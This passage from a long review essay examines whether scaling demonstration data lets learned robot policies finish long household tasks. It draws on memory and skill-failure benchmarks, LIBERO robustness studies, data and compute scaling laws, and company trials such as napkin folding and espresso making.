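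The policy also seemed better at recovering from mistakes, as one would expect from Tedrake's argument for scale. For example, it picked up a beetroot it had dropped, and it sometimes used its other arm after an error, although the demonstrations contain almost no recoveries. In 2025, policies trained on a single task made no attempt to recover, while one trained on many tasks made tentative attempts. Larchenko and colleagues think the variety of the 100 tasks helped, but they do not report how often recovery succeeded.

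They also collected recovery data directly. On the task of setting up a coffee station, adding 70 human corrections raised the Q-score from 0.267 to 0.367, but given the number of attempts, that difference was too small to rule out chance. On the radio task, scripted recoveries raised success from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. Preparing such recoveries for all 100 tasks would have taken too long.

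For 14 tasks on which their policy was weak, the team instead let GPT-6 Astra control the robot after it had practised on other layouts. Astra's average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. The team chose most of these tasks because Astra had done better on them in trials, so the comparison favours Astra. Astra was also about 17 times slower than real time. Still, the result shows that the robot was physically able to do some long tasks that the learned policy almost always failed.

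Averages from He and colleagues imply that the 50 new BEHAVIOR tasks last about 5.1 minutes, compared with 6.6 minutes for the older ones. Their system completed 43.8% of the new tasks and 38.1% of the old. This fits a modest effect of length, but BEHAVIOR's tasks also differ in their objects, rooms and required skills, which could make the new ones easier, so it cannot show precisely how success changes with length.

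If training on more long demonstrations mainly taught policies to follow longer instructions, their success on LADDER's tasks should approach that of LADDER's own policies when given perfect subgoals. To do better than that, they would also have to improve at the physical work.

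## What failed attempts reveal about generalisation

A failed attempt shows where a robot stopped, but often not why. If a robot leaves a plate in the sink, it may have missed its grasp, treated the plate as already washed, or approached the sink from an angle it had never practised. More demonstrations of the same kind would help much more with some of these problems than with others. Researchers have tried to distinguish the causes by changing one condition at a time, or by labelling what the robot did in each failed run.

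### Execution and memory

Chen and colleagues designed LongBench to test two difficulties separately on a real robot arm. In five of its ten tasks, the robot can always see what to do next, while in the other five, the right action depends on something that happened earlier. The team trained six policies on the same 100 demonstrations per task and gave each policy ten attempts at every task. Each score is the average percentage of a task's phases that the robot completed.

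| Policy | Uses past images | Current view is enough | History matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | 86.3 | 37.3 |
| Diffusion Policy | No | 51.2 | 21.2 |
| MemoryVLA | Yes | 49.1 | 45.3 |
| SmolVLA | No | 46.6 | 42.6 |
| CronusVLA | Yes | 42.4 | 32.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 32.7 | 16.6 |

π0, the predecessor of π0.5, did well when it could see everything it needed. It sorted waste perfectly and scored 91.3 at stacking blocks, and both tasks take almost 700 control steps. A long sequence of movements was therefore not enough to defeat it. Its score fell by more than half on the tasks that required history, although those tasks were about as long.

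Chen and colleagues distinguish four kinds of ambiguity in these tasks:

- **Completion:** the scene looks finished before it is, so the robot may stop too early.
- **Count:** the image does not show how many times the robot has repeated an action.
- **Subtask branch:** similar views occur in different parts of the task and require incompatible actions. A robot halfway through swapping two blocks may not be able to tell which one it has already moved.
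- **Cross-episode:** similar views require different actions in different runs, depending on something much earlier.

A policy that sees only the current image cannot tell how many times it has wiped a plate if the plate looks the same after each wipe. Suppose a person wipes the plate four times in every demonstration. The person continues after three of the wipes and stops after the fourth, so the policy can at best learn to stop after any wipe with a probability of one in four. It then makes exactly four wipes in 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 11%, of attempts, however many demonstrations it was trained on. π0 still scored 65.0 on LongBench's wiping task, where a robot can earn points for completing some of the phases without getting the count right.

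Stored history helped with some tasks but not others. MemoryVLA, which retrieves information from earlier images, had the best score on the wiping task, 82.5. On repeated placement, which also required counting, it scored only 27.5, while SmolVLA scored 43.8 without any history. SmolVLA also outscored it at hiding a block, 55 to 24.

The policies with memory often went wrong in the early phases of the task, whereas simply forgetting too much should have made them fail late. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policies may have stored the wrong details, or settled too soon on a wrong interpretation of what had happened. The team calls its analysis "diagnostic rather than causal", and the policies differ in size, earlier training and how well they control the arm. MemoryVLA, for instance, may have lost some points by fumbling a block. With ten attempts per task, chance could also explain some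 of the smaller differences.

People who favour scaling can reply that 100 demonstrations are too few to learn which parts of a long history matter. The simulated furniture experiments support this, since policies with 12 to 20 frames of history did very well after 1,000 demonstrations. But a robot needs far more than 20 frames to clean a kitchen for fifteen minutes. More data could help with memory, but only if the policy has access to the relevant history.

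### Weak links

A robot can also fail a long task because it is bad at one of the skills involved. In *Behavior-Skill*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided 10,000 demonstrations of 50 BEHAVIOR tasks into 235,492 short skills, such as opening a door or picking something up. They tested policies on one skill at a time. For each test, the simulator restored the situation in which a person had begun that skill, so earlier mistakes could not affect the result. The robot had twice as long as the person had taken to complete the skill.

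Even under these conditions, π0.5 completed only 48.4% of the skills and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 completed 42.5%. The team had trained both models with a separate instruction for each skill. When it trained them on the same demonstrations with only the instruction for the whole task, they completed 42.4% and 36.9%.

Naming the current skill therefore added only about six percentage points, far less than naming one object at a time did in LADDER. One likely reason is that these policies had trained on the same whole tasks, whereas LADDER's had trained mostly on short ones. The restored scene also gives a policy clues about what to do next.

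Success varied a lot between skills. Both policies were good at moving to a place or releasing an object, but poor at closing doors, opening lids and pouring, which require precise contact or careful use of an object. The same skill could also be easy in one task and hard in another. One version of π0.5 opened the door in 78% of tests from the hot dog cooking task, but in only 9% of tests from the microwave popcorn task. Ma and colleagues point to differences in the objects and their surroundings. Success at opening one door is therefore weak evidence that a policy can open doors in general.

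The demonstrations contain about 24 skills each on average. A robot would need to succeed at each skill about 99.6% of the time to complete 24 in a row nine times out of ten without retries. A single weak skill can also make a robot fail the whole task, so the task score may not show how many skills it can do. For example, π0.5 scored zero on the whole task of washing a baseball cap, although it could do 80% of the skills when it started each from a restored state.

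More data of the same kind could plausibly fix many of these weaknesses. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) trained policies to fold a pair of shorts twice with a real two-armed robot. One policy, π0, never succeeded after training on 100 demonstrations but succeeded in 52% of attempts after 200. Modest improvements in each of several difficult movements could produce such a jump.

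Three other models still scored zero after 200 demonstrations. π0's broad earlier training may have helped, but the comparison does not isolate that effect, because Zhang and colleagues trained π0 on each task separately and two of the other models on all the tasks together.

Supporters of scaling can also propose collecting more demonstrations of the weakest skills, or letting robots practise them. That would not be enough if the recordings leave out something essential, such as touch, which Brooks emphasises. Larchenko and colleagues also achieved a higher overall score in BEHAVIOR without a clear fall in missed grasps, though they had no more demonstrations per task.

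### Handoffs between skills

A robot can succeed at one skill and still leave itself in a bad position for the next. It may drive to a drinks can but stop just out of reach, or open a door and turn away from the object it needs. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied such handoffs in BEHAVIOR. An orchestrator called skills based on π0.5 one at a time. A vision-language model checked the camera images every 200 control steps, and the orchestrator could then move on, retry or change the plan.

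When the team started each skill from a clean snapshot of a human demonstration, the robot succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts (87%), including 28 of 29 attempts to pick something up. The team then had the same networks carry out whole tasks, with each skill starting wherever the last one ended. In one round of ten tasks, only 100 of 232 skill attempts succeeded (43%), and the robot finished one task.

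The drop from 87% to 43% probably exaggerates the problem, because the second figure counts repeated attempts at the same difficult step and covers a different mix of skills. Even so, the robot made less progress through its tasks than an 87% success rate would predict. At that rate for every skill, a robot that stopped at its first failure would have completed about 45% of the planned steps on average. The real robot averaged 19.5% over 30 runs, even though it could retry. This comparison may also overstate the gap somewhat, because a person scored the runs against one reference plan and gave no credit for other valid plans.

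Rui and colleagues' results from clean snapshots look much better than those in *Behavior-Skill*, where picking things up was one of the weakest skills. Rui and colleagues used specialised networks for different groups of skills, tested far fewer cases, and had a vision-language model and human reviewers judge success, whereas *Behavior-Skill* checked exact conditions in the simulator. If the true success rate from clean snapshots is lower than 87%, handoffs explain less of the failure on whole tasks.

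The researchers also sorted 130 of the failed attempts by cause:

| Cause | Failed attempts | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 58 | The gripper reaches an object but fails to hold it |
| Finding the target | 37 | The object is out of view, or the robot picks the wrong one |
| Not ready for the next skill | 35 | The robot stops beyond arm's reach |

These counts are rough because they rely on the vision-language model's explanations. Two people checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed that the skill had failed in 20 of 21 cases, but they did not check the causes. The largest group consists of control failures, some of which might also have happened from a clean start.

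A change to the system's checks gives more direct evidence about handoffs. The system first counted a navigation step as complete once the robot reached the right area, and the robot finished none of the ten tasks. When the team required the target to be within arm's reach, the robot finished one task, turning on a radio. Both versions used the same networks and starting scenes, but tried each task only once.

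Rui and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that more demonstrations from clean starting points would not fully close the gap, because the skills already work well from there. The problem they describe resembles the compounding error that DAgger addresses, except that here even a successful skill can leave the robot in a situation that the next skill handles badly.

A defender of the strict claim can answer that an orchestrator creates some of these handoffs by splitting the task into separate skills. An end-to-end policy trained on complete tasks also learns from the transitions between skills. But human demonstrations of complete tasks show the positions in which a person finishes each step, and these may be tidier than the ones the robot reaches. Practising whole tasks, or having its own attempts corrected, would give the robot experience of the positions it reaches itself, with or without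 an orchestrator.

### Missing checks and recovery

In *HELM*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a robot cannot check its work. They ran OpenVLA, a VLA from 2024, 200 times on LIBERO-Long and had two people label the 83 failures. Memory problems accounted for 41%, as when the robot repeated a placement it had already finished. Another 33% involved missing checks, which let the robot attempt actions that could not work. In the remaining 26%, the robot carried on after a mistake as if nothing had gone wrong.

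The percentages are hard to interpret because they add up to exactly 100%, even though 18% of the failures had more than one label. The large share of failures attributed to memory is also surprising, because *RMBench* reports that everything relevant in LIBERO-Long stays visible. A robot that repeats a finished step there may have misread the scene rather than forgotten the step.

The team also tested possible remedies:

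| Version of OpenVLA | Success on LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|
| 8 past frames | 58.4% |
| 32 past frames | 63.8% |
| 64 past frames | 65.1% |
| Further training on 50,000 steps of robot attempts | 69.3% |
| Perfect record of completed subgoals | 72.4% |
| Complete HELM system | 81.5% |

The complete system adds a searchable memory, a network that predicts whether the next action will fail, and a controller that can return to an earlier state and try again. It outperforms a system given a perfect record of completed subgoals, so memory was not the only problem.

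Recovery made a large difference when the researchers disturbed the scene between subgoals, for example by moving an object up to five centimetres. OpenVLA recovered in 12.3% of cases and the complete system in 54.2%. A version that had to continue from the disturbed state instead of going back recovered in 38.7%. That version is more realistic for changes a robot can't undo, such as a spilled drink.

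Zeng and colleagues tested only OpenVLA and Octo, another 2024 model, and only in simulation, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that these weaknesses persist whatever the size of the model. In a later comparison in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026), π0.5 reached 96.2% on LIBERO-Long without any of HELM's additions. Even for OpenVLA, further training on the robot's own attempts helped more than showing the model eight times as many past frames.

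Proponents of scaling therefore have a strong reply on LIBERO-Long. But the benchmark is not a demanding test of recovery, because a policy that rarely makes mistakes has little need to correct them.

### Familiar sequences in unfamiliar scenes

LIBERO tests policies on the tasks they trained on, with the objects in almost the same places, so copying demonstrations might be enough to do well. Grachev and colleagues tested this with a program that has no trained policy. It compares the current images, instruction, robot position and elapsed time with stored demonstrations, finds 13 similar moments and blends the movements that followed them. It succeeded in 91.7% of attempts across LIBERO and 81.4% on LIBERO-Long. A high LIBERO score is therefore weak evidence that a policy can recombine its skills, although this result does not prove that VLAs work in the same way as the program.

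In October 2025, two benchmarks began testing policies on altered versions of LIBERO. One of them, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), changed things like the lighting, the camera position and the arm's starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose, and π0's fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the objects, their positions and the tasks. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. One policy could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policies had largely memorised sequences of movements.

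Part of the LIBERO-PRO evidence was faulty. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's code gave policies the original instruction even when it scored them on a new task, so a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. The table shows average results after Chen, Hou and colleagues corrected the error.

| Change from the training tasks | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
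|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 93% |
| Instruction reworded | 96% | 92% |
| Objects look different | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swap places | 27% | 1% |
| Instruction asks for something new | 26% | 20% |

Both policies coped well with changes that barely altered the required movements, but usually failed when they had to move differently. On LIBERO-Long, π0.5 succeeded 9.4% of the time after objects swapped places. The new tasks were physically possible. In one group where π0.5 scored 11%, a simple program that read the instruction and knew the objects' exact positions succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts.

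The team labelled what π0.5 did instead in 381 of its attempts at altered tasks. In 69%, it carried out a sequence it had learned in training, usually the one for the original task but sometimes one for a different task. It followed the new requirement, at least approximately, in 27%, and moved without any recognisable plan in 4%. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar failure on their real robot, when the instruction "put sponge in pot" triggered the routine for cleaning a dish.

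When the researchers moved the target by ten centimetres, π0.5 usually followed it, so the robot was not simply replaying fixed movements. When they put a different object in the target's usual place and then shifted that object, π0.5 reached accurately for it in all nine attempts, even though it was the wrong object. The robot could see the object and adjust its movements, but it chose the wrong action. This fits LADDER's finding that policies with working skills often fail when a longer instruction requires them to combine those skills in a new way.

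Instructions matter more than the original LIBERO-PRO results suggested. Fei and colleagues also thought that policies tended to ignore language, because OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on one group of tasks when the instruction was blank. But blank instructions clearly lowered its performance on LIBERO-Long. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about their conclusion, because most instructions in their benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, had stray technical settings attached.

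Newer models have closed much of the performance gap on LIBERO-Plus. In Grachev and colleagues' tests on 420 altered tasks, π0 scored 42.9% and π0.5 scored 85.5%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that scores 87.8% overall and 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose. This is good evidence that better models and training can overcome some failures that looked fundamental in 2025.

But Grachev and colleagues' copying program also scored 82.4% on those 420 tasks, higher than seven of the nine VLAs they tested. LIBERO-Plus therefore mostly measures whether a policy can keep doing a familiar task under new conditions. π0.5 does that well but usually fails when the objects swap places, so progress on one test does not guarantee progress on the other.

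### Repetition and variety

Chen, Hou and colleagues tested whether more demonstrations would help by training policies on between 25% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations. Even the policies trained on all of them succeeded at least 34 percentage points less often when objects swapped places or the task changed than on the original tasks.

They attribute this to what the demonstrations have in common. If the bowl is always on the left, a policy can succeed by learning to reach left whenever the instruction mentions a bowl. Another thousand demonstrations with the bowl on the left would fit that rule as well as the correct one. The policy needs examples in which the same instruction requires a different movement and the image shows which movement is right.

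An experiment on a real arm compared two sets of 400 demonstrations. One showed a single layout, and the other showed four layouts that required the robot to reach in different directions. The table gives the results for object positions that neither set included.

| Training with 400 demonstrations | Successes in new positions |
|---|---|
| One layout | 3 of 40 |
| Four layouts | 30 of 40 |
| Four layouts, with contrasting examples trained together | 35 of 40 |

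The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the improvement came from their variety and, in the last row, from how the team used them. Four layouts were enough for the robot to handle many positions it had never seen. This is encouraging for the strict claim, because nobody could record every arrangement of a kitchen.

A robot can also learn more from varied recordings than it does with standard training. CALVIN's demonstrations include the same instructions in scenes that require different movements. When π0.5 was trained on matching pairs of these demonstrations, its success rate at completing five short tasks in a row rose from 58% to 76% without any new recordings. This result comes from one training run of each version, and CALVIN still gives the robot one instruction at a time.

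Longer sequences were harder. On LIBERO-Long, varied demonstrations and paired training raised the success rate from 12.7% to 34.7% when objects had swapped places, while success on the original layouts stayed at about 93%. The added examples changed where objects were placed, but not the instructions or the order of the steps, so the experiment does not show whether varying the steps would teach a policy to recombine them.

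## Measurements of scaling on real robots

The real-arm test in which four layouts beat one shows that variety helps, but not how long adding more would keep helping. Researchers try to predict this with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to the amount of data, the size of the model or the compute. They fit these formulas to measurements at several sizes.

### What a tenfold increase buys

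Most scaling laws are power laws. For data, the formula is

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of data, D_c is a constant that depends on the task, and the exponent α sets how quickly the error falls. Increasing the data tenfold multiplies the error by 10^−α, whatever the starting point. If α is 0.5, a tenfold increase cuts an error of 20% to about 6.3%, and another cuts it to 2%. The second increase removes far fewer errors than the first and needs ten times as much new data.

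### Variety in short tasks

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough early measurements on real robots, which cover two short tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, pours water into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and sets it on a pad, facing forward. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that was easy to carry from place to place.

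The team, based mainly at Tsinghua University, trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 objects, places, or object-place pairs. Each policy then made 40 attempts with objects or in places it had never seen. Testers gave each step up to three points, and the team converted the points to a score between 0 and 1. To limit bias, testers ran the policies in random order from identical starting positions. The project used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot attempts.

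The gap between the score and a perfect score of 1 roughly followed a power law. The table gives the exponents and, in brackets, how much of the gap would remain after a tenfold increase.

| What increased | Pouring water | Placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.703 (20%) | 0.697 (20%) |
| Places | 0.844 (14%) | 0.466 (34%) |
| Places, each with its own object | 0.579 (26%) | 0.683 (21%) |

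For the mouse task, the law in the last row gives a score of about 0.40 after training in 3 places and 0.88 after 30.

Adding demonstrations with the same places and objects helped much less. When the team used 16 places with four objects in each and varied the number of demonstrations from 64 to 6,400, scores stopped rising at about 800. With 32 places and one object in each, they stopped rising at about 1,600, or 50 demonstrations per place. The team then collected data in this second way for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts, respectively, in new places.

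Enlarging the part of the network that processes images raised the pouring score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then 0.90. Enlarging the part that generates actions brought no similar gain. Its three sizes scored 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83, with the largest doing worst.

These results are good evidence that a robot can learn a short skill well enough to use it in an unfamiliar room. They provide little evidence about long tasks, because each policy learned one task with two or three steps. The scores also include partial credit for attempts that failed to finish the task. The policy that scored 0.92 at pouring completed the whole task 85% of the time.

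Removing the last few errors could also require a lot of data. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take demonstrations in 1,191 places, each with its own mouse. At 50 demonstrations per place, that is almost 60,000 demonstrations of a two-step task, more than the project collected for all its tasks together.

### Trends across published studies

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, looked for scaling trends in 327 papers on robots that use large models. Only 13% of the papers included a scaling study. From these, the researchers took 147 trends for amount of data and 43 for model size, each with at least three data points. They also found 24 trends for compute, all in one paper. They fitted a separate curve to each trend and concluded that success rates follow power laws and improve with scale notably faster than language models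 do.

Sartor and Thompson list a data exponent of 0.076 for language models, which means that ten times as much text lowers the error by only 16%, and halving the error takes about 9,000 times as much. Comparing this with the robot trends is weak evidence, because the language exponent describes errors in predicting the next word, while the robot trends describe success at tasks. The curves fitted to the robot results also have three adjustable numbers, and such a curve can usually pass close to three points even if the true relationship isn't a power law. Researchers may also be more willing to publish a scaling curve when it rises.

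*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2025) covers models that imitate recorded behaviour or predict how the world will change, and its measurements are closer to those for language models. Prediction errors also follow power laws, but the coefficients depend heavily on the task, the architecture and how the model divides its input into units. Sartor and Thompson give a range of 0.03 to 0.31 for the compute exponents. Ten times the compute could therefore reduce the error by anywhere from 7% to 51%, so an exponent measured on one robot system is a poor guide to how another will scale.

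### Hundreds of thousands of hours

Companies have since collected much larger datasets. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of people and devices handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. That is about 31 years of data, compared with one year in the dataset behind Goldberg's argument about the data shortage. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week and said collection was speeding up. At 10,000 hours a week, it would need almost five more years to reach ten times the original total.

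The company mainly measured next-action prediction error, the difference between the movement a model predicts and the one in a recording it was not trained on. On a long task left out of pretraining, models with 1 billion weights soon stopped improving, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company also trained the models further on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining lowered the error on every set, following a power law.

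Generalist AI separately tested success on real robots, in blind comparisons between models. Models with more pretraining succeeded more often on average, even with only 5.6 hours of recordings of the tasks. The best models combined all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task recordings, and reached 99% success in some cases. This is evidence that pretraining improves success on real robots as well as prediction scores. But the company ran the tests itself and doesn't give the number of attempts in its text, and its formula predicts action error rather than success.

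The next model, GEN-1, used half a million hours of data, according to The Robot Report. Generalist AI trained its base model on recordings from cheap devices worn by people, without any robot data. It then added several techniques, including reinforcement learning and human guidance, so any improvement over GEN-0 could not be attributed to the extra data alone. The company acknowledged that some jobs need success rates above 99%.

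Generalist AI reports that its GEN-1.5 model can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. In Park's terms, this is a gain in width because it makes new tasks easier to add, but a demonstration that short cannot show a robot how to complete a 15-minute chore.

Xiaomi (2026) measured the effect of scale on robot success more directly. It pretrained its model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, on more than 100,000 hours of recordings made with hand-held grippers in over 1,700 settings. It then adapted the model to real robots with other data, including more than 7,200 hours from robots in real homes. As Xiaomi increased the pretraining data and the model size, prediction error fell and the adapted robots succeeded more often in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. Their success rate showed no sign of levelling off.

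Xiaomi's data preparation may affect performance on long tasks. Xiaomi cut the recordings into fixed-length clips and used a vision-language model to describe what changed in each one. Training on these clips teaches a policy how to make the next change, such as moving a cup to a shelf, but gives it less practice at deciding which change should come next. The later training on instructions may provide some of that practice, but how much cannot be determined from success rates averaged over tasks.

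The company also tested how quickly its model learned four new tasks. It gave π0.5 the same amount of data for comparison.

| Task | Xiaomi, under 10 hours | π0.5, under 10 hours | Xiaomi, under 40 hours | π0.5, under 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Refilling a printer | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Loading laundry | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Packing a box | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
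| Average | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

Xiaomi's model did better with an average of under 10 hours of data per task than π0.5 did with under 40, which suggests that broad pretraining can replace a lot of task-specific data. But the models also differ in other ways, so the gap may not come entirely from pretraining.

Every success rate for a single task is a multiple of 10%, so each could come from as few as ten attempts. Seven successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. The apparent drop in printer refilling, from 70% to 60% with more data, could then come from one extra failure.

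### What an average can hide

Another company, Embo (2026), plans to pretrain one model on internet video, train it further on experience from humanoid robots and improve it with reinforcement learning, including practice in imagined scenes. Its team has worked on Dreamer and other world models.

Average task success for Cortex, Embo's 35-billion-weight model from November 2026, follows a power law over a 400-fold range of compute. Task success is closer to what a household cares about than prediction error is. But the power law can't continue indefinitely, because success can't exceed 100%.

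The average also combines very different results. Cortex succeeds 93% of the time at placing a bowl in a dishwasher but only 24% of the time at taking one out. If every attempt were independent, a robot with these rates would load five bowls without a mistake about 70% of the time and unload five without a mistake less than 0.1% of the time. Even if it noticed every failure and could try three times per bowl, it would unload all five only about 6% of the time.

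The same improvement in the average can therefore have different effects on a chore. At these rates, a robot that has to load one bowl and later unload it would succeed 22% of the time. Raising either rate by six percentage points would raise the average of the two by three points, but the chore's success rate would rise to about 24% if loading improved and to 28% if unloading did. A smooth scaling curve for average success is weak evidence of progress on long chores unless the weakest skills improve as well.

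### Which added data helps

The experiments so far mostly add more data of one kind. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, by Lin, Arora and colleagues at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, compares different kinds of data. The team, at the Toyota Research Institute, trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones.

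The starting point was 523 hours of demonstrations for the target robot, covering 403 tasks. The team then added up to five kinds of data, in different combinations and at different stages of training:

- **Images with text:** examples that teach a model to recognise objects and reason about space. These improved performance on new tasks, in scenes that looked different, and with unfamiliar instructions.
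- **Descriptions of robot movements:** captions for the existing demonstrations. These helped in the same areas, especially when a language model wrote them.
- **Recordings from other robots:** 1,150 hours from 12 robot setups. These helped most when the team used them early and then trained on the target robot alone.
- **Videos of people:** 2,271 hours. These helped when a model described the movements in words.
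- **Actions converted to discrete codes:** no significant overall benefit. One type made performance on new tasks worse, and codes inferred from video helped only when there was little data from the target robot.

None of the additions significantly changed success on simulated tasks the policy had already trained on, but together the useful kinds raised average success on eight new simulated tasks to 72.6%. Some of the new tasks required the robot to place several objects in sequence or recombine skills it had learned separately. This is encouraging because LADDER's policies often failed at that kind of recombination.

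The study also included three longer tasks on a real two-armed robot: packing items into a string bag, pouring ingredients into soup and putting away clean dishes. The tasks averaged 13 steps and 93 seconds. None appeared in the pretraining data, but the team trained the policies further on 200 demonstrations of each task before testing. The results therefore show how well a robot learns a new long task from complete examples, not whether it can perform one from an instruction alone.

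Each policy had 30 attempts per task. The policy trained on all the useful data averaged 90.2% task completion, a 22.8% improvement over a policy pretrained only on the target robot's data. The weaker policies mostly failed at precise movements, such as fitting a cap onto a bottle or grasping a transparent cup. The best policy made these movements consistently, so the broader data had improved physical skill in the middle of a long task.

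The completion score counts partial progress, so it is a more generous measure than the share of attempts that finish the whole task. If the score weighted 13 steps equally, 90.2% would mean the robot missed an average of about 1.3 steps per attempt. The robot could then have finished all 13 steps in anywhere from none to about 90% of its attempts. If each step had an independent 90.2% chance of success, it would finish all 13 about 26% of the time.

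With the same number of demonstrations per task, the best policies in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge usually failed, but those tasks took more than four times as long on average. The two results are consistent with robots needing more data for longer and more varied tasks, but they differ in too many other ways to measure that effect.

### Why better predictions may not lengthen tasks

Prediction error is popular because a computer can measure it without using a robot, by comparing a model's output with thousands of hours of recordings. But Lin, Hu and colleagues found that it was often a poor indicator of how well their robots performed, so they used human testers.

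One reason is compounding error, which does not show up when predictions are compared with recordings. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, compounding error grew even as prediction error fell.

Average prediction error can also fall without the robot succeeding more often, because a few moments may decide the outcome. Suppose a task has 1,000 control steps and success depends on the ten in which the gripper closes on a handle. If the other 990 predictions become twice as accurate and those ten stay the same, average error falls by almost half, but the robot drops the object just as often.

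Squared error, a common way to score predictions, can even give a bad policy the better score. For example, people in the recordings might pass a glass 10 centimetres to its left half of the time and 10 centimetres to its right the other half. A policy that always goes left matches half of the recordings and misses the others by 20 centimetres, so its average squared error is 200 square centimetres. A policy that aims for the middle hits the glass every time, but it is only 10 centimetres from every recording, so its average squared error is 100.

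Besides prediction error, Generalist AI uses a second measure that rises when a model produces movements unlike those in the recordings. Among eight pretraining datasets, the one that gave the highest prediction error on workplace tasks gave the lowest (best) score on the second measure. The company found that models with low scores on both measures tended to do better after further imitation training, while some models with high prediction error may be better suited to reinforcement learning.

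Prediction error still has some use. Generalist AI and Xiaomi both found that larger-scale pretraining lowered it and raised success on real robots. It is unclear whether the gain carries over to each step of a long task.

### How much longer tasks could become

Suppose it does, and the failure rate per subgoal falls with scale according to one of the exponents α above. If failures are rare and independent, a tenfold increase in scale multiplies the task length a robot can reach by 10^α.

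| Exponent | What it originally described | Gain in length from ten times the scale | Scale needed for ten times the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | Language-model error as text increases | 1.2 times | about 14 trillion times |
| 0.31 | Top of the range for imitation and world models as compute increases | 2.0 times | about 1,700 times |
| 0.579 | Pouring score as places and objects increase | 3.8 times | about 53 times |
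| 0.683 | Mouse score as places and objects increase | 4.8 times | about 29 times |

A robot that succeeds at 90% of subgoals completes about 7 in a row half the time. A tenfold increase in scale would extend that to about 8 with the lowest exponent and 33 with the highest. Scaling alone would therefore be a reasonable plan for getting a robot to clean a kitchen if the highest exponent holds, but hopeless if the lowest does.

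A limit below which the error cannot fall would matter even more. Many scaling laws include one by adding a constant:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α + E

If E is a 1% failure rate per subgoal, no amount of data will let the robot complete more than about 69 subgoals in a row half of the time. Such a limit might exist because the robot has no sense of touch, or because its policy cannot remember what it has done. Lin, Hu and colleagues judged six data points per curve too few to estimate E. Their scaling law for the mouse task still leaves the robot about 12 percentage points short of a perfect score after training in 32 places, so an E of one point would be hard to detect.

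The strict claim depends on this limit as well as on the exponent. To test both, researchers would need to vary scale and task length together. Lin, Hu and colleagues, Generalist AI and Xiaomi varied scale, while LADDER varied task length using the same trained policies. LADDER's end-to-end policies placed one object 85.4% of the time but never completed a five-object task. If more data raised the one-object success rate to 97%, the five-object rate would be about 86%, assuming each placement succeeded independently. If the five-object rate instead stayed near zero, the extra data would have taught the robot to place an object more reliably but not to continue to the next one.

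## Company trials in homes and workplaces

Companies have tried large learned policies on whole jobs, such as making coffee or tidying a living room. These trials are more relevant to a household than a scaling curve is. But the companies choose the job, the place and usually the footage. They also use "long-horizon" both for a short cycle that a robot repeats all day and for a single task with many different steps.

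### Repeating a short cycle for hours

DYNA-1, a model from DYNA Robotics, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, or about one every 100 seconds. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that it succeeded 99.4% of the time and worked at roughly 60% of human speed.

At that success rate, about five of the 850 folds failed. Each failure affected only one napkin, because the robot started afresh with the next. If the 850 folds had been steps in a single task that one failure could ruin, the robot would have finished it less than 1% of the time. The run is a very good measure of one short skill because it includes so many attempts. It provides little evidence about memory or planning, since the next step was always to fold another napkin.

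Rivière and Denain describe a DYNA robot that folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with a 99% acceptance rate. Figure's humanoid sorted parcels for an hour in an uncut video. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, and the robot was about four times slower than an average worker.

Making espresso is a longer and more varied cycle. The robot has to wait for the grinder and the coffee machine, pour liquids and wipe the machine afterwards. Physical Intelligence's page *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot that made drinks for 18 hours, from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, but doesn't give the number of drinks. The conference paper on the same model, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), reports 13 hours of continuous running.

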